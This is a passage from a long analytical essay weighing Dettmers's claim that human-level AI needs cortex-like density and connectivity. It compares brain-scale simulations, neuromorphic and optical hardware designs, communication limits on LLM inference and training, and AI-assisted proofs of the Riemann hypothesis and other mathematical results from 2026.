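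| *CerebroSim* | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not published |

Machines can therefore run brain-scale networks, but they use at least hundreds of thousands of times as much power as a brain, and the networks with a published speed run well below real time. The third step of Dettmers's argument, that an equivalent machine must be much larger and use much more power, is correct for every machine in the table.

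### A race to simulate one square millimetre

Most of these runs differ in size, detail and hardware, which makes it hard to tell how fast the technology is improving. A standard test is more useful for this, and a model published by Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann in 2014 serves as one. It represents the cortex beneath one square millimetre of its surface, with about 77,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 0.3 billion synapses. Its neurons have as many synapses as real cortical neurons. Earlier models had left out connections to save computing time, and nobody could be sure how much that changed the activity.

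At first, one second of this activity took several minutes to compute. Groups working on ordinary processors, GPUs and brain-inspired hardware then began competing to run it faster. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) collected the results in *Constructive community race*. They counted a run only if the statistics of its spikes matched reference data, since a less accurate simulation is easy to speed up. They also measured the energy used per synaptic event, meaning one spike taking effect at one synapse.

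| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Microjoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 ordinary processors | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2022 | 2 ordinary processors | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | 1 gaming GPU | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 0.048 |

SpiNNaker, a machine from the University of Manchester, links large numbers of small, low-power processor cores. The neuroAIx team used FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture, and configured them specifically for spiking networks. In five years the energy per event fell about 200-fold, and the fastest system went from slower than a brain to 20 times faster than one.

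Newer chips explain part of this, but SpiNNaker became 20 times faster in a year with only twice as many boards of the same chips. The gain came mainly from its programmers distributing the neurons better. Its chips use a manufacturing process from around 2000, with features about ten times as large as those of the processors it competed with. Design clearly matters as well as density, which is a problem for an argument that relies heavily on density.

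A machine simulating a whole cortex in real time would use roughly 4.8 megawatts if each of the cortex's 10^14 synapses received one spike per second and each of these events took 0.048 microjoules. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that energy per event stays the same in a machine hundreds of thousands of times as large, where spikes would have to travel further and pass through more switches. Senk and colleagues put the energy per event in a brain at between 19 and 760 femtojoules, which is at least 60,000 times less.

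### When communication takes longer than computing

The race also showed that the delay in sending messages between computers limits how fast they can simulate a small neural network. The benchmark advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so a machine running 100 times faster than a brain has to finish each step, including the exchange of spikes, in one microsecond. A modern network link between two computers takes about half a microsecond to deliver even the smallest message, and older links took five.

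Delays inside a single GPU can limit speed just as much. A GPU runs a program in separate batches, and starting each one takes at least 2.5 microseconds. One leading simulation program starts four batches per step, so those starts take at least 10 microseconds, and the program can't run more than about ten times faster than real time, however fast the arithmetic is. Distance adds little to either kind of delay, because light in a fibre covers 100 metres in half a microsecond.

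Simula, Pastorelli and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time cortical simulations*, measured what happens when the same network runs on more and more processor cores. They simulated ten seconds of activity in networks of different sizes, with 1,125 synapses per neuron:

| Neurons | Parallel processes | Computing time | Share spent on communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 4 | 31.5 s | 0.6% |
| 20,480 | 32 | 9.15 s | 22.7% |
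| 20,480 | 256 | 237 s | 91.7% |
| 1.28 million | 4 | 4,341 s | 0.1% |
| 1.28 million | 256 | 561 s | 48.1% |

The small network ran slightly faster than real time with 32 processes but took 26 times as long with 256. Dettmers described the same behaviour in GPU clusters.

The small network produced about 65 spikes per simulated millisecond, at 12 bytes each, which is less than a kilobyte of data. After every simulated millisecond, each process sent a message to every other process, even though most had no spike to report. With 256 processes, that made about 65,000 messages. The exchange took about 22 milliseconds. Light can travel more than 4,000 kilometres through fibre in that time, and the machine fits in a room. Simula and colleagues concluded that the problem was the fixed delay of each message, not a lack of bandwidth.

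The larger network, with 64 times as many neurons, still benefited from all 256 processes because each process had more to compute between exchanges. For a network of a given size, then, adding processors stops helping beyond some number. The calculation with light delays also showed such a limit, but here the overhead of each message sets it far lower than distance would.

*CerebroSim* largely solved the same problem at whole-brain scale. Its messages averaged 357 bytes, but the links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sending each message separately would use only about 4 per cent of the available bandwidth. The program therefore bundles messages going in the same direction, passes the bundles from node to node, and sorts and regroups them on the way.

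The program also takes advantage of the brain's slow axons. A spike in the model takes an average of 76 simulation steps to arrive, so the program can send it early, while the processors are doing other work, and hold it at the destination until it is due. Each process also communicates with only about 19,000 others on average, out of nearly 295,000. Compared with standard methods, which send most spikes to every process, these changes made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast.

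The researchers then tested whether communication would cancel the benefit of a larger machine. They enlarged the network and the machine together, from 144 nodes to 18,432, and efficiency fell only to 91 per cent. The same stretch of brain time took about a tenth longer to simulate on a machine 128 times the size. Including the time to set up and close down the simulation, efficiency fell to 77 per cent.

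They also kept the network the same size and added nodes. The whole-brain network ran almost 3.8 times as fast on four times as many nodes. The half-brain network sped up nearly as much when its nodes were first quadrupled, but then doubling them to 18,432 made it only about 1.5 times as fast, because there was no longer enough computation to overlap with the communication. Dettmers is right that this limit exists, but for a brain-sized network it evidently lies beyond the size of the machine that is now the fastest on the TOP500 list.

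The processors still spend most of their time waiting, mainly for scattered synapses to be fetched from memory, which faster arithmetic wouldn't speed up. The simulation performed 24 × 10^15 operations per second, about 1 per cent of its nodes' peak rate.

### Chips that compute where they store

Processing in memory saves the energy of fetching synaptic strengths by doing the arithmetic where they are stored, as the brain does. One design is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at every crossing, whose conductance (how easily it lets current through) represents a synaptic strength. The chip applies a voltage to each row to represent an input. Each resistor then passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up on the column's wire. The grid therefore multiplies the inputs by the synaptic strengths and adds up the results for every neuron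 in one step.

Hasler and Marr (2013), in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, described an even more compact version, in which a single transistor acts as a synapse. The transistor stores the synapse's strength as trapped electric charge, like a cell of flash memory, responds to a spike much as a real synapse does, and can change its strength with learning. They estimated that brains are 10^8 to 10^9 times as efficient as digital chips can ever be, but thought that analogue circuits with 10-nanometre features could match the brain's efficiency if neurons fired rarely and communicated mostly with their neighbours. They considered a human-brain-scale system "quite possible", though no one has built an analogue machine anywhere near that size.

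The best-known large analogue system is BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University. It gives every neuron its own circuit and connects 384 chips on a single uncut silicon wafer. Senk and colleagues report that it runs 10,000 times faster than a brain and uses about 12 nanojoules per synaptic event, a quarter of the neuroAIx figure. But a wafer can't yet hold even the benchmark's 77,000 neurons with all their synapses, so this result is for a reduced version. Dedicated circuits are fast because neurons don't share hardware, but this also makes them take up a lot of space.

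Most of the largest brain-inspired machines are digital. They consist of many small cores, each with its own memory beside it, and each core simulates hundreds or thousands of neurons one after another. They are also event-driven, so a core looks up a synapse only when a spike arrives for it.

Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, contains 1,152 Intel Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. It can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts. According to Intel, it can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a brain would. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, from 2025, has 960 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, and uses about 2 kilowatts. The Technical University of Dresden planned its SpiNNaker2 machine for at least 5 billion neurons on about 5 million cores. SpiNNaker2's designers expected its chips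 to be about ten times as dense and as energy-efficient as the original SpiNNaker's.

These machines are much further from a cortex than their neuron counts suggest. Darwin Monkey has about as many neurons as a rhesus monkey's cortex, but only about 50 synapses per neuron. Hala Point has about 110 per neuron, while a human cortical neuron has around 6,000. Holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which would draw 2 megawatts and fill roughly 110 equipment racks, not counting the hardware to connect them. They would fit in a large room and draw less than a tenth of the power that LineShine does, but about 100,000 times as much as a brain. Storing data next to the circuits that use it therefore hasn't by itself brought machines close to the brain's efficiency.

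### A design for a brain that communicates with light

Digital machines of this kind still send their spikes over shared lines, where messages can queue. Primavera and Shainline (2021), in *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware*, worked out what it would take to give every connection its own optical path. In their design, each neuron has a light source that flashes when the neuron fires. A waveguide, a channel for light on the chip, carries the flash past all the neuron's targets, and each target's synapse takes a little of the light. The flash signals only that the neuron has fired. Electronic circuits at each synapse detect it, apply the synaptic strength and handle learning.

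They compared a room-temperature version made from ordinary semiconductors with a superconducting version cooled to about 4 degrees above absolute zero. The superconducting detectors can register a single photon. One that catches 70 per cent of the photons reaching it will detect 99 per cent of flashes that average about 7 photons, whereas an ordinary detector would need about 5,000 photons per flash. But the refrigerator uses about a thousand watts for every watt of heat it removes, so the two versions use about the same energy per spike. The cooled version can still use light sources a thousand times weaker.

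Space is a more serious constraint. To decide how many connections each neuron needs, Primavera and Shainline used a formula for networks in which any two neurons are equally likely to be connected. If a signal has to pass through an average of *L* connections to get from one neuron to another in a network of *N*, each neuron needs about

*k* = exp[(ln *N* − 0.577) / (*L* − 0.5)]

connections. For a million neurons, this is almost 7,000 if *L* is 2 but only about 200 if *L* is 3. They chose 2.5, which takes about 750.

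A 30-centimetre wafer can hold a million neurons with that many connections, but only if it has at least five layers of waveguides. Superconducting synapses would be about 30 micrometres wide, so they would also need eight layers of electronics. Semiconductor synapses could fit in one layer if they were 10 micrometres wide. A network with as many neurons as the human cortex would need about 10,000 of these wafers. Engineers would stack them in columns and connect them with beams of light and optical fibres.

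However, ten thousand wafers with 750 synapses per neuron would hold fewer than 10^13 synapses, under a tenth of the cortex's 10^14. Matching the cortex at the same density would take more than 130,000 wafers. Shainline's 2018 figures imply 500,000, and the newer design needs fewer because it stacks its circuits.

Primavera and Shainline found that neither power nor cooling rules the machine out. They calculated that with 10 megawatts, less than some supercomputers use, the neurons of a brain-scale system could fire about 10,000 times per second on average, even with rather inefficient optical links. Liquid helium can remove only about a watt of heat per square centimetre, compared with hundreds for ordinary chip cooling, but the superconducting circuits would release so little heat that this is probably enough. The machine would be enormous and, if it worked, thousands of times faster than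 a cortex.

Manufacturing is still the main obstacle, as it was for Shainline's 2018 design. Silicon emits light very poorly, and nobody knows how to put a million efficient light sources on a wafer alongside the other parts. According to the design study, no existing technology was ready. The study supports the view that physics allows a fast machine far larger than a brain, but it gives little reason to expect one soon.

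### Random wiring

None of these networks can think, and for the simulations at least, speed is not the reason. A person's knowledge and skills depend on which neurons connect to which and how strongly. No one has measured that for a human cortex, so the networks' builders mostly set it at random. In *CerebroSim*, the wiring is random except that brain scans determine roughly how many connections run between one block of tissue and another.

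Random wiring reduces the memory a simulation needs. Instead of storing every synapse, the program can regenerate a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires, by restarting the random-number generator from the same seed. In a test on a small part of the network, this cut memory use to about a third of what storing the synapses took. A network that had learned something could not use this method, because no formula would reproduce its synapses. The memory figures for random networks therefore understate the memory a learned network would need, although LineShine would probably have room for one of the same size.

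The microcircuit benchmark depends even less on its individual synapses. Senk and colleagues note that the statistics used to check the simulation don't change if every synapse of a given type has the same average strength. The benchmark is a good test of how quickly a machine can deliver spikes, but passing it doesn't require the network to process any information.

Lu and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model could perform a brain function. They adjusted their model until its activity matched brain scans of the person it was based on, with a correlation of 0.93 for the brain at rest. The person then rated how pleasant a series of pictures was, and they used the model's activity to predict the ratings, with a correlation of 0.58. But the model's input was reconstructed from scans of the person's own visual cortex during the task, so the person's brain had already processed the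 pictures. The result shows that activity spreads through the model somewhat as it does through a brain.

One way to get real wiring is to copy it from a brain. Shapson-Coe and colleagues needed 1.4 petabytes to store images of one cubic millimetre of cortex. At that rate, images of a whole human cortex would take up about 665 exabytes (665 billion gigabytes), and software would have to trace every axon through them almost without error. The other way is to let a simulated network learn, as a child does. Neuroscientists don't know the rules well enough to do this, and Senk and colleagues report that even the best software can't yet handle slow learning in models much larger than the microcircuit.

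Speed would then matter, because at a real-time factor of 65, ten years of experience would take 650 years to simulate. At neuroAIx's factor of 0.05, it would take six months, but that machine simulates only 77,000 neurons.

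## What limits the speed and growth of large AI systems

Simulated brains mostly have random wiring, but AI companies run very large networks that have learned to do useful work. The biggest need many chips at once, so their speed is good evidence of how much speed a network loses by being large.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, on average about three-quarters of an English word. To choose a token, the model passes lists of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of weights. Each layer must finish before the next can start. The model then adds the new token to the text and goes through the stack again.

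At each layer, the chips have to read the weights from memory. Each chip holds only part of each table, so the chips also have to combine their partial results before continuing.

A model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens per second spends 10 milliseconds on each token, or 0.1 milliseconds on each layer. In mice, a signal took about 10 milliseconds to get from the touch area of the cortex to the nearby movement area. The model gets through a layer in about a hundredth of that time, though a layer doesn't do the same work as an area of cortex.

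Real services run at similar speeds. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports 62.2 tokens per second for that model, which was released in September 2026, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't publish how many layers its models have, but if Fable 5.1 had 100 layers, each would take 0.16 milliseconds per token.

These speeds are partly a commercial choice. Processing many customers' texts together makes each token cheaper, because each reading of the weights serves all the texts, but each customer waits longer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers can pay twice the normal price for a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly.

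### The best number of chips

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculated how fast a model could write if cost didn't matter. In the simplest version, the time per token on *P* chips is

*t* = *M*/(*PB*) + 2*Lrh*(√*P* − 1)

The first term is the time to read the weights, where *M* is their total size and *B* is the memory bandwidth of one chip. The second is the time to combine results, where *L* is the number of layers, *r* is the number of exchanges in each layer (usually four), and *h* is the time a message takes to go from one chip to the next, about a microsecond. The best way to divide a large table is in both directions, like a chessboard. Each exchange then involves a row of about √*P* chips and has to go along the row twice.

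Each exchange takes about 400 times as long as light takes to cross a data centre. Nearly all of this delay comes from the chips and switches rather than from distance.

For a model with 80 layers and 70 billion parameters (weights) of 2 bytes each, one H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read all the weights, if its memory could hold them. With 26 H100s, reading takes 1.6 milliseconds and the exchanges between them take 2.6, which allows about 234 tokens per second. With 1,000 H100s, reading takes almost no time but the exchanges take nearly 20 milliseconds, and the speed drops to about 51 tokens per second. Dettmers described this effect in 2020. The formula exaggerates it for very large groups, because engineers would pass results along a branching tree instead of a row.

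The same formula gives these maximum speeds:

| Model | Parameters | Best number of H100s | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM-540B | 540 billion | 79 | 86 |

As a rule of thumb, the time a large AI model takes per token grows with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model 100 times as large takes about ten times as long. Measurements of Google's PaLM models fit this well: the shortest times were 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion parameters, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. Wen and Chklovskii found the same square-root relationship between delay and size in brains, though for unrelated reasons.

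Extending the formula to a model with 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse in the cortex, goes far beyond the sizes that anyone has tested and leaves out the limited bandwidth between chips. If the number of layers keeps growing as it has in past models, this one would have about 530. Storing it at 2 bytes per parameter would take at least 2,500 H100s, and with that many the formula gives about 0.23 seconds per token, or about four tokens per second, which is roughly the speed of speech. Each layer would take 0.44 milliseconds, still more than 20 times faster than the step between areas in the mouse. On these figures, a network would have to be much larger than the cortex before its layers became as slow as the cortex's stages.

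Erdil concludes that communication delays between chips limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. Cutting these delays to an eighth would reduce the time per token to about a quarter, while increasing memory bandwidth eightfold would only halve it. Both estimates assume that engineers choose the best number of chips again after the change.

Providers can also get more than one token from each pass through the layers. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. If each guess has an 80 per cent chance of being accepted, five guesses produce an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. After accounting for this method and more realistic delays, Erdil estimates that H100s could run Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, at no more than 122 tokens per second.

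### Services that write thousands of tokens per second

Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, had already beaten that figure, with a reported 969 tokens per second on the same model. My AI News' *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model Nearly 7x Faster Than GPU Clouds* (2026) reports a similar speed for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model. KDnuggets' *Top 5 Super Fast LLM API Providers* lists a Cerebras service that runs a smaller model, gpt-oss-120B, more than three times as fast. By comparison, vLLM, free software for running models, reached 163 tokens per second for a single user on GPUs with Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters.

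The fastest of these services runs Gemma 4 31B on 256 Groq 3 LPX chips. NVIDIA says these chips keep all the weights in SRAM, the fast memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Before the model runs, a program calculates exactly when each piece of data will cross each link, so the chips don't have to request data or wait for a free link. They also start sending results while still calculating the rest.

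| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not published | 62 | 16 ms |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | GPUs | 163 | 6.1 ms |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 981 | 1.0 ms |
| gpt-oss-120B | Cerebras | up to 3,115 | 0.32 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B | 256 Groq 3 LPX chips | 3,431 | 0.29 ms |

The Groq system produces a token in 0.29 milliseconds, less time than a signal takes to cross one synapse. It was faster on programming questions, at 4,767 tokens per second. This variation with the kind of text suggests speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens in one pass through the layers. A single pass therefore probably takes longer than 0.29 milliseconds, perhaps a millisecond or more.

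The Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6 results show that the limits for H100s come from the design of those machines. In 2020, Dettmers correctly expected wafer-sized chips to give a large boost. Neither result shows that a much larger model could run as fast, because Gemma 4 31B is fairly small and Kimi K2.6 uses only some of its parameters for each token.

### Why training is harder to speed up

During training, a model predicts the tokens in a batch of existing text, and the chips calculate how to change each weight to improve the predictions. They combine these changes across the cluster, update the weights and start on the next batch. Each update depends on the previous one, so the updates have to happen in order.

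Supplying the text is easy. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a set of models for estimating AI hardware performance, gives a data rate for text of under a megabyte per second for a single machine. It treats the exchange of results as a much more serious problem with two separate causes, the amount of data a given method has to exchange and the layout of the network that carries it.

A company can reduce the number of updates by using larger batches, which also give the chips more work to do in parallel. But beyond the critical batch size, adding more text to a batch barely improves each update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used this limit to estimate the largest possible three-month training run.

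They assumed a model with 100 blocks, each with two multiplications in a row. An update needs a pass forward through the blocks and another back, so it takes 400 multiplications in sequence. Starting a multiplication and exchanging its result takes at least 9 microseconds, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips there are. Three months therefore allows at most about 2.2 billion updates. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model could train on 9 × 10^15 tokens. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter then gives 4.4 × 10^14 parameters. At about six operations per parameter for each token, training takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

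A model at this limit would have more than four times as many parameters as the cortex has synapses. The limit is very uncertain because it depends on the square of the batch size, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite another estimate of how the critical batch size grows, which would allow far larger training runs.

Bandwidth becomes a limit much sooner. A chip's share of a large matrix multiplication is like a block, with the amount of arithmetic proportional to its volume and the amount of data the chip exchanges proportional to its surface area. If engineers use eight times as many chips and halve each side of the block, each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but exchanges a quarter of the data, so it moves twice as much data per operation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that H100s start spending much of their time waiting for data in three-month runs that total about 2 × 10^28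 FLOP.

When bandwidth runs short, each chip gets less done, but the cluster as a whole still gets faster as it grows. Adding chips stops helping only when delay becomes the limit. Clusters in 2024 were far from that limit, because a typical multiplication in training took a GPU 1 to 10 milliseconds, at least 100 times the 9-microsecond delay.

The bandwidth limit would rise to 4 × 10^29 FLOP if engineers could connect all the H100s as quickly as the eight in a single machine, and to 5 × 10^31 FLOP if they also made every delay ten times shorter. But money would run out first, because a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. Training a model with 10^14 parameters by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would take slightly more than 10^30 FLOP.

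### Have the clusters of 2026 reached these limits?

Training runs have probably not reached the bandwidth limit, the size at which H100s begin to lose much of their efficiency. In late 2024, the limit was about 100 times the size of the largest training run, and training runs were growing 4.2-fold per year. On that trend, the largest runs of late 2026 would be about 18 times as large as those of 2024 and a sixth of the limit. This is an extrapolation, because AI companies have become secretive about their training. As a rough check, a million B200s running for three months at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate would perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, a third of the limit.

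The limit has probably risen too. According to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, older Nvidia machines connect eight chips with the fastest links, giving them 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of shared memory, while newer racks connect 72 chips, with 14 to 20 terabytes. More of the heavy traffic can therefore stay on fast links.

Spreading a training run over several sites adds little light delay if each site holds a complete copy of the model, because the sites then exchange data only when they update the weights. Suppose two sites 1,000 kilometres apart use a total of about 60,000 H100s to train a trillion-parameter model on batches of 4 million tokens. They would complete roughly one update per second. Light takes 5 milliseconds to travel between the sites, and an exchange needs two trips in sequence, so distance would add about 1 per cent to the time. Each site would also have to receive about 2 terabytes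 per update, as much as the ordinary network connections of 40 GPUs can carry in a second. If the sites instead split each multiplication between them, they would have to exchange results about 400 times per update, and light delay alone would add 4 seconds.

Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, keeping the heaviest traffic within groups of closely connected chips. Larger runs are harder to split between sites. By the same assumptions, two sites sharing a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would complete about eight updates per second, and each would receive roughly 200 terabytes per second. The time light takes to travel between the sites would still be less than a tenth of the time for each update, but companies would need an enormous number of long-distance fibres.

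### Dettmers and Fu on how much growth is left

By December 2025, Dettmers was relying less on the density of the cortex and more on the cost of progress. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that each equal step of improvement in AI takes several times as much computation as the last. While GPU performance per dollar grew at the same rate, each step cost about the same. But he thinks performance per dollar peaked around 2018, so each step now costs several times as much as the last. He also thinks scaling has one or perhaps two years left as a result.

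GPUs have become faster since 2018. Dettmers attributes this to changes that can't be repeated, such as circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and number formats that shrank from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. His own research examined which small formats work best, and he believes any further change would trade memory for speed or the reverse. He expects improvements in how chips are connected within racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027. He says adding arithmetic circuits wouldn't help because memory couldn't supply them with data.

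Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied with an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he points out that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that services running finished models often use less than 10 per cent. He thinks designing software and hardware together could recover much of the rest. He also argues that today's models are outdated evidence, because companies trained them on older chips and had yet to make full use of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones.

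The two debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026 and agreed that AI agents were already very useful. Earlier that month, Dettmers had written that AI produced more than 95 per cent of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, mostly from his dictation.

Fu's figures contradict Dettmers less than they seem to, because chips are idle largely for the reason Dettmers gives. By Erdil's formulas, an H100 has to work on about 300 texts at once before its arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. If it handles 30, it can use at most a tenth of its arithmetic capacity, however good the software is. And raising the use of chips in training from 20 to 100 per cent would give a one-time fivefold gain, equal to a little over a year of growth at the 2024 rate.

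But the Cerebras and Groq results support Fu's more general point. They came from redesigning memory and communication, which Dettmers considers the bottleneck. Gains from software alone vary. vLLM's developers got about 10 per cent more work from the same machines on Qwen 3.5 by combining steps of the calculation.

### What the chips and models of 2026 show

Rental prices seem to support Dettmers's claim about cost, but comparing prices on the same date hides much of the progress, because owners of old chips have to cut their prices to compete with new ones. At the prices Erdil used in 2025, a dollar bought up to 1.1 × 10^18 operations on a V100 from 2017, 0.75 × 10^18 on an A100 from 2020 and 1.7 × 10^18 on an H100 from 2022. The gain from the V100 to the H100 was only about 60 per cent over five years. The energy efficiency of GPUs has also kept improving, doubling about every 2.7 years.

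Even so, Dettmers is right that energy efficiency isn't improving fast enough to offset the growth in training. If the cost of computation fell as quickly as its energy use, a company whose training runs grew 4.2-fold per year would still have to more than triple its spending each year, reaching about 34 times the original amount after three years. No company could keep that up for long, so growth in training runs will have to slow unless chips improve much faster. This is a limit on budgets, though, and doesn't show that a machine as capable as the cortex is impossible.

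The models released in 2026 give mixed support for Dettmers's prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 scored only 5.7 per cent higher than its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, at double the price per token. This fits the pattern he predicted. But by September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the cheaper Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62. Fable 5.1 reached 66, the highest score so far, at 20 per cent more per task than Fable 5. In November, Anthropic charged 20 per cent less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon did slightly better than the previous version at about 17 per cent lower cost per task.

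Progress continued through 2026, and some of it came with lower prices. None of this shows how much of the progress came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, and prices also depend on what companies choose to charge. The index is also a poor measure of long-term progress because its scores change when Artificial Analysis revises the tests. Fable 5, for example, had 64.9 points in June and 62 in September.

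Dettmers's two-year forecast for the end of scaling runs to December 2027, so it is too early to say whether he is right. Fu's claim about newer hardware is also largely untested. Nesov expected OpenAI to have enough of Nvidia's 72-chip racks to offer a much larger model only by mid to late 2026, so few models released by December are likely to have made full use of them.

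## What large AI systems can do, and how much energy they need

The second step of Dettmers's argument is that human-level intelligence needs about as much computation as a cortex performs, with its parts linked about as tightly. One way to test this claim is to see whether machines in data centres, which are spread over far more space than a brain, can do work that used to need very capable people. Token speeds and benchmark scores are much weaker tests.

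### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, which correspond to points on a plane. The places where this function equals zero determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from its overall trend. Riemann guessed that all these zeros, apart from an easily found set, lie on one straight line.

In the summer of 2026, someone at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude failed, but it did prove that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros satisfy the hypothesis. The previous best result was 41.6 per cent. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

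On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to his letter, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

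The proof derives from an argument by Stepanov about a version of the problem with functions in place of whole numbers. That argument relies on multiplicity, which is how many times over a function is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum of length *X*, Claude proposed a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. His timeline starts on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends 41 days later.

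Alpöge published the proof, which has 17 million lines, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 of its files compiled without errors and that its main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and had run it through several independent checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false result.

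The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that the problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he had more recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. It's hard to see how a system that only recombined familiar arguments could have contributed so much to this proof.

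### A 15,000-page proof in 24 days

AI systems can also work on a very large project for weeks. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how Claude took 11 days in September 2026 to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The company Axiom Math then tried a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

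Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The agents started from a plan of the proof and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean, or 1.8 million lines a day. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, describe a problem in one published argument, which the project avoided by using a different argument.

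People guided both projects, and Axiom's started from a result that mathematicians already accepted. In both, agents could also use Lean to check immediately whether a step was valid, an advantage that few jobs offer.

### How much computation a proof takes

Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the Riemann proof took (Grey Enlightenment, *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, 2026). OpenAI did publish figures for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to the passages Willison (2026) quotes from it, agents running an unreleased model found the proof in about 88 hours, writing about 130 billion tokens and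 sending 2.7 million messages.

That is 410,000 tokens per second, or as much as 6,600 copies of Claude Fable 5.1 would write at its normal speed. OpenAI has not published the size of its model. If the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, the whole effort took

1.3 × 10^11 tokens × 2 × 10^12 operations = 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Training took far more. If the largest training runs of late 2026 are about a sixth of the bandwidth limit that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated, as their growth rate suggests, they use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. How long a brain would need for the same number of operations depends on whose estimate of the brain is right:

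| Computation | Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith) | Brain at 10^21 FLOP/s (Dettmers) |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | 8 years | 4 minutes |
| Largest training run | 95,000 years | 5 weeks |

The right-hand column is a serious problem for Dettmers's argument. The first row leaves out the text that the agents read, but even if they read a hundred tokens for each one they wrote, a brain would perform as many operations in just over seven hours. On his figures, a machine that had used as much computation in total as a brain performs in five weeks solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Either a brain does much less than 10^21 FLOP/s, or most of its computation isn't needed for mathematics.

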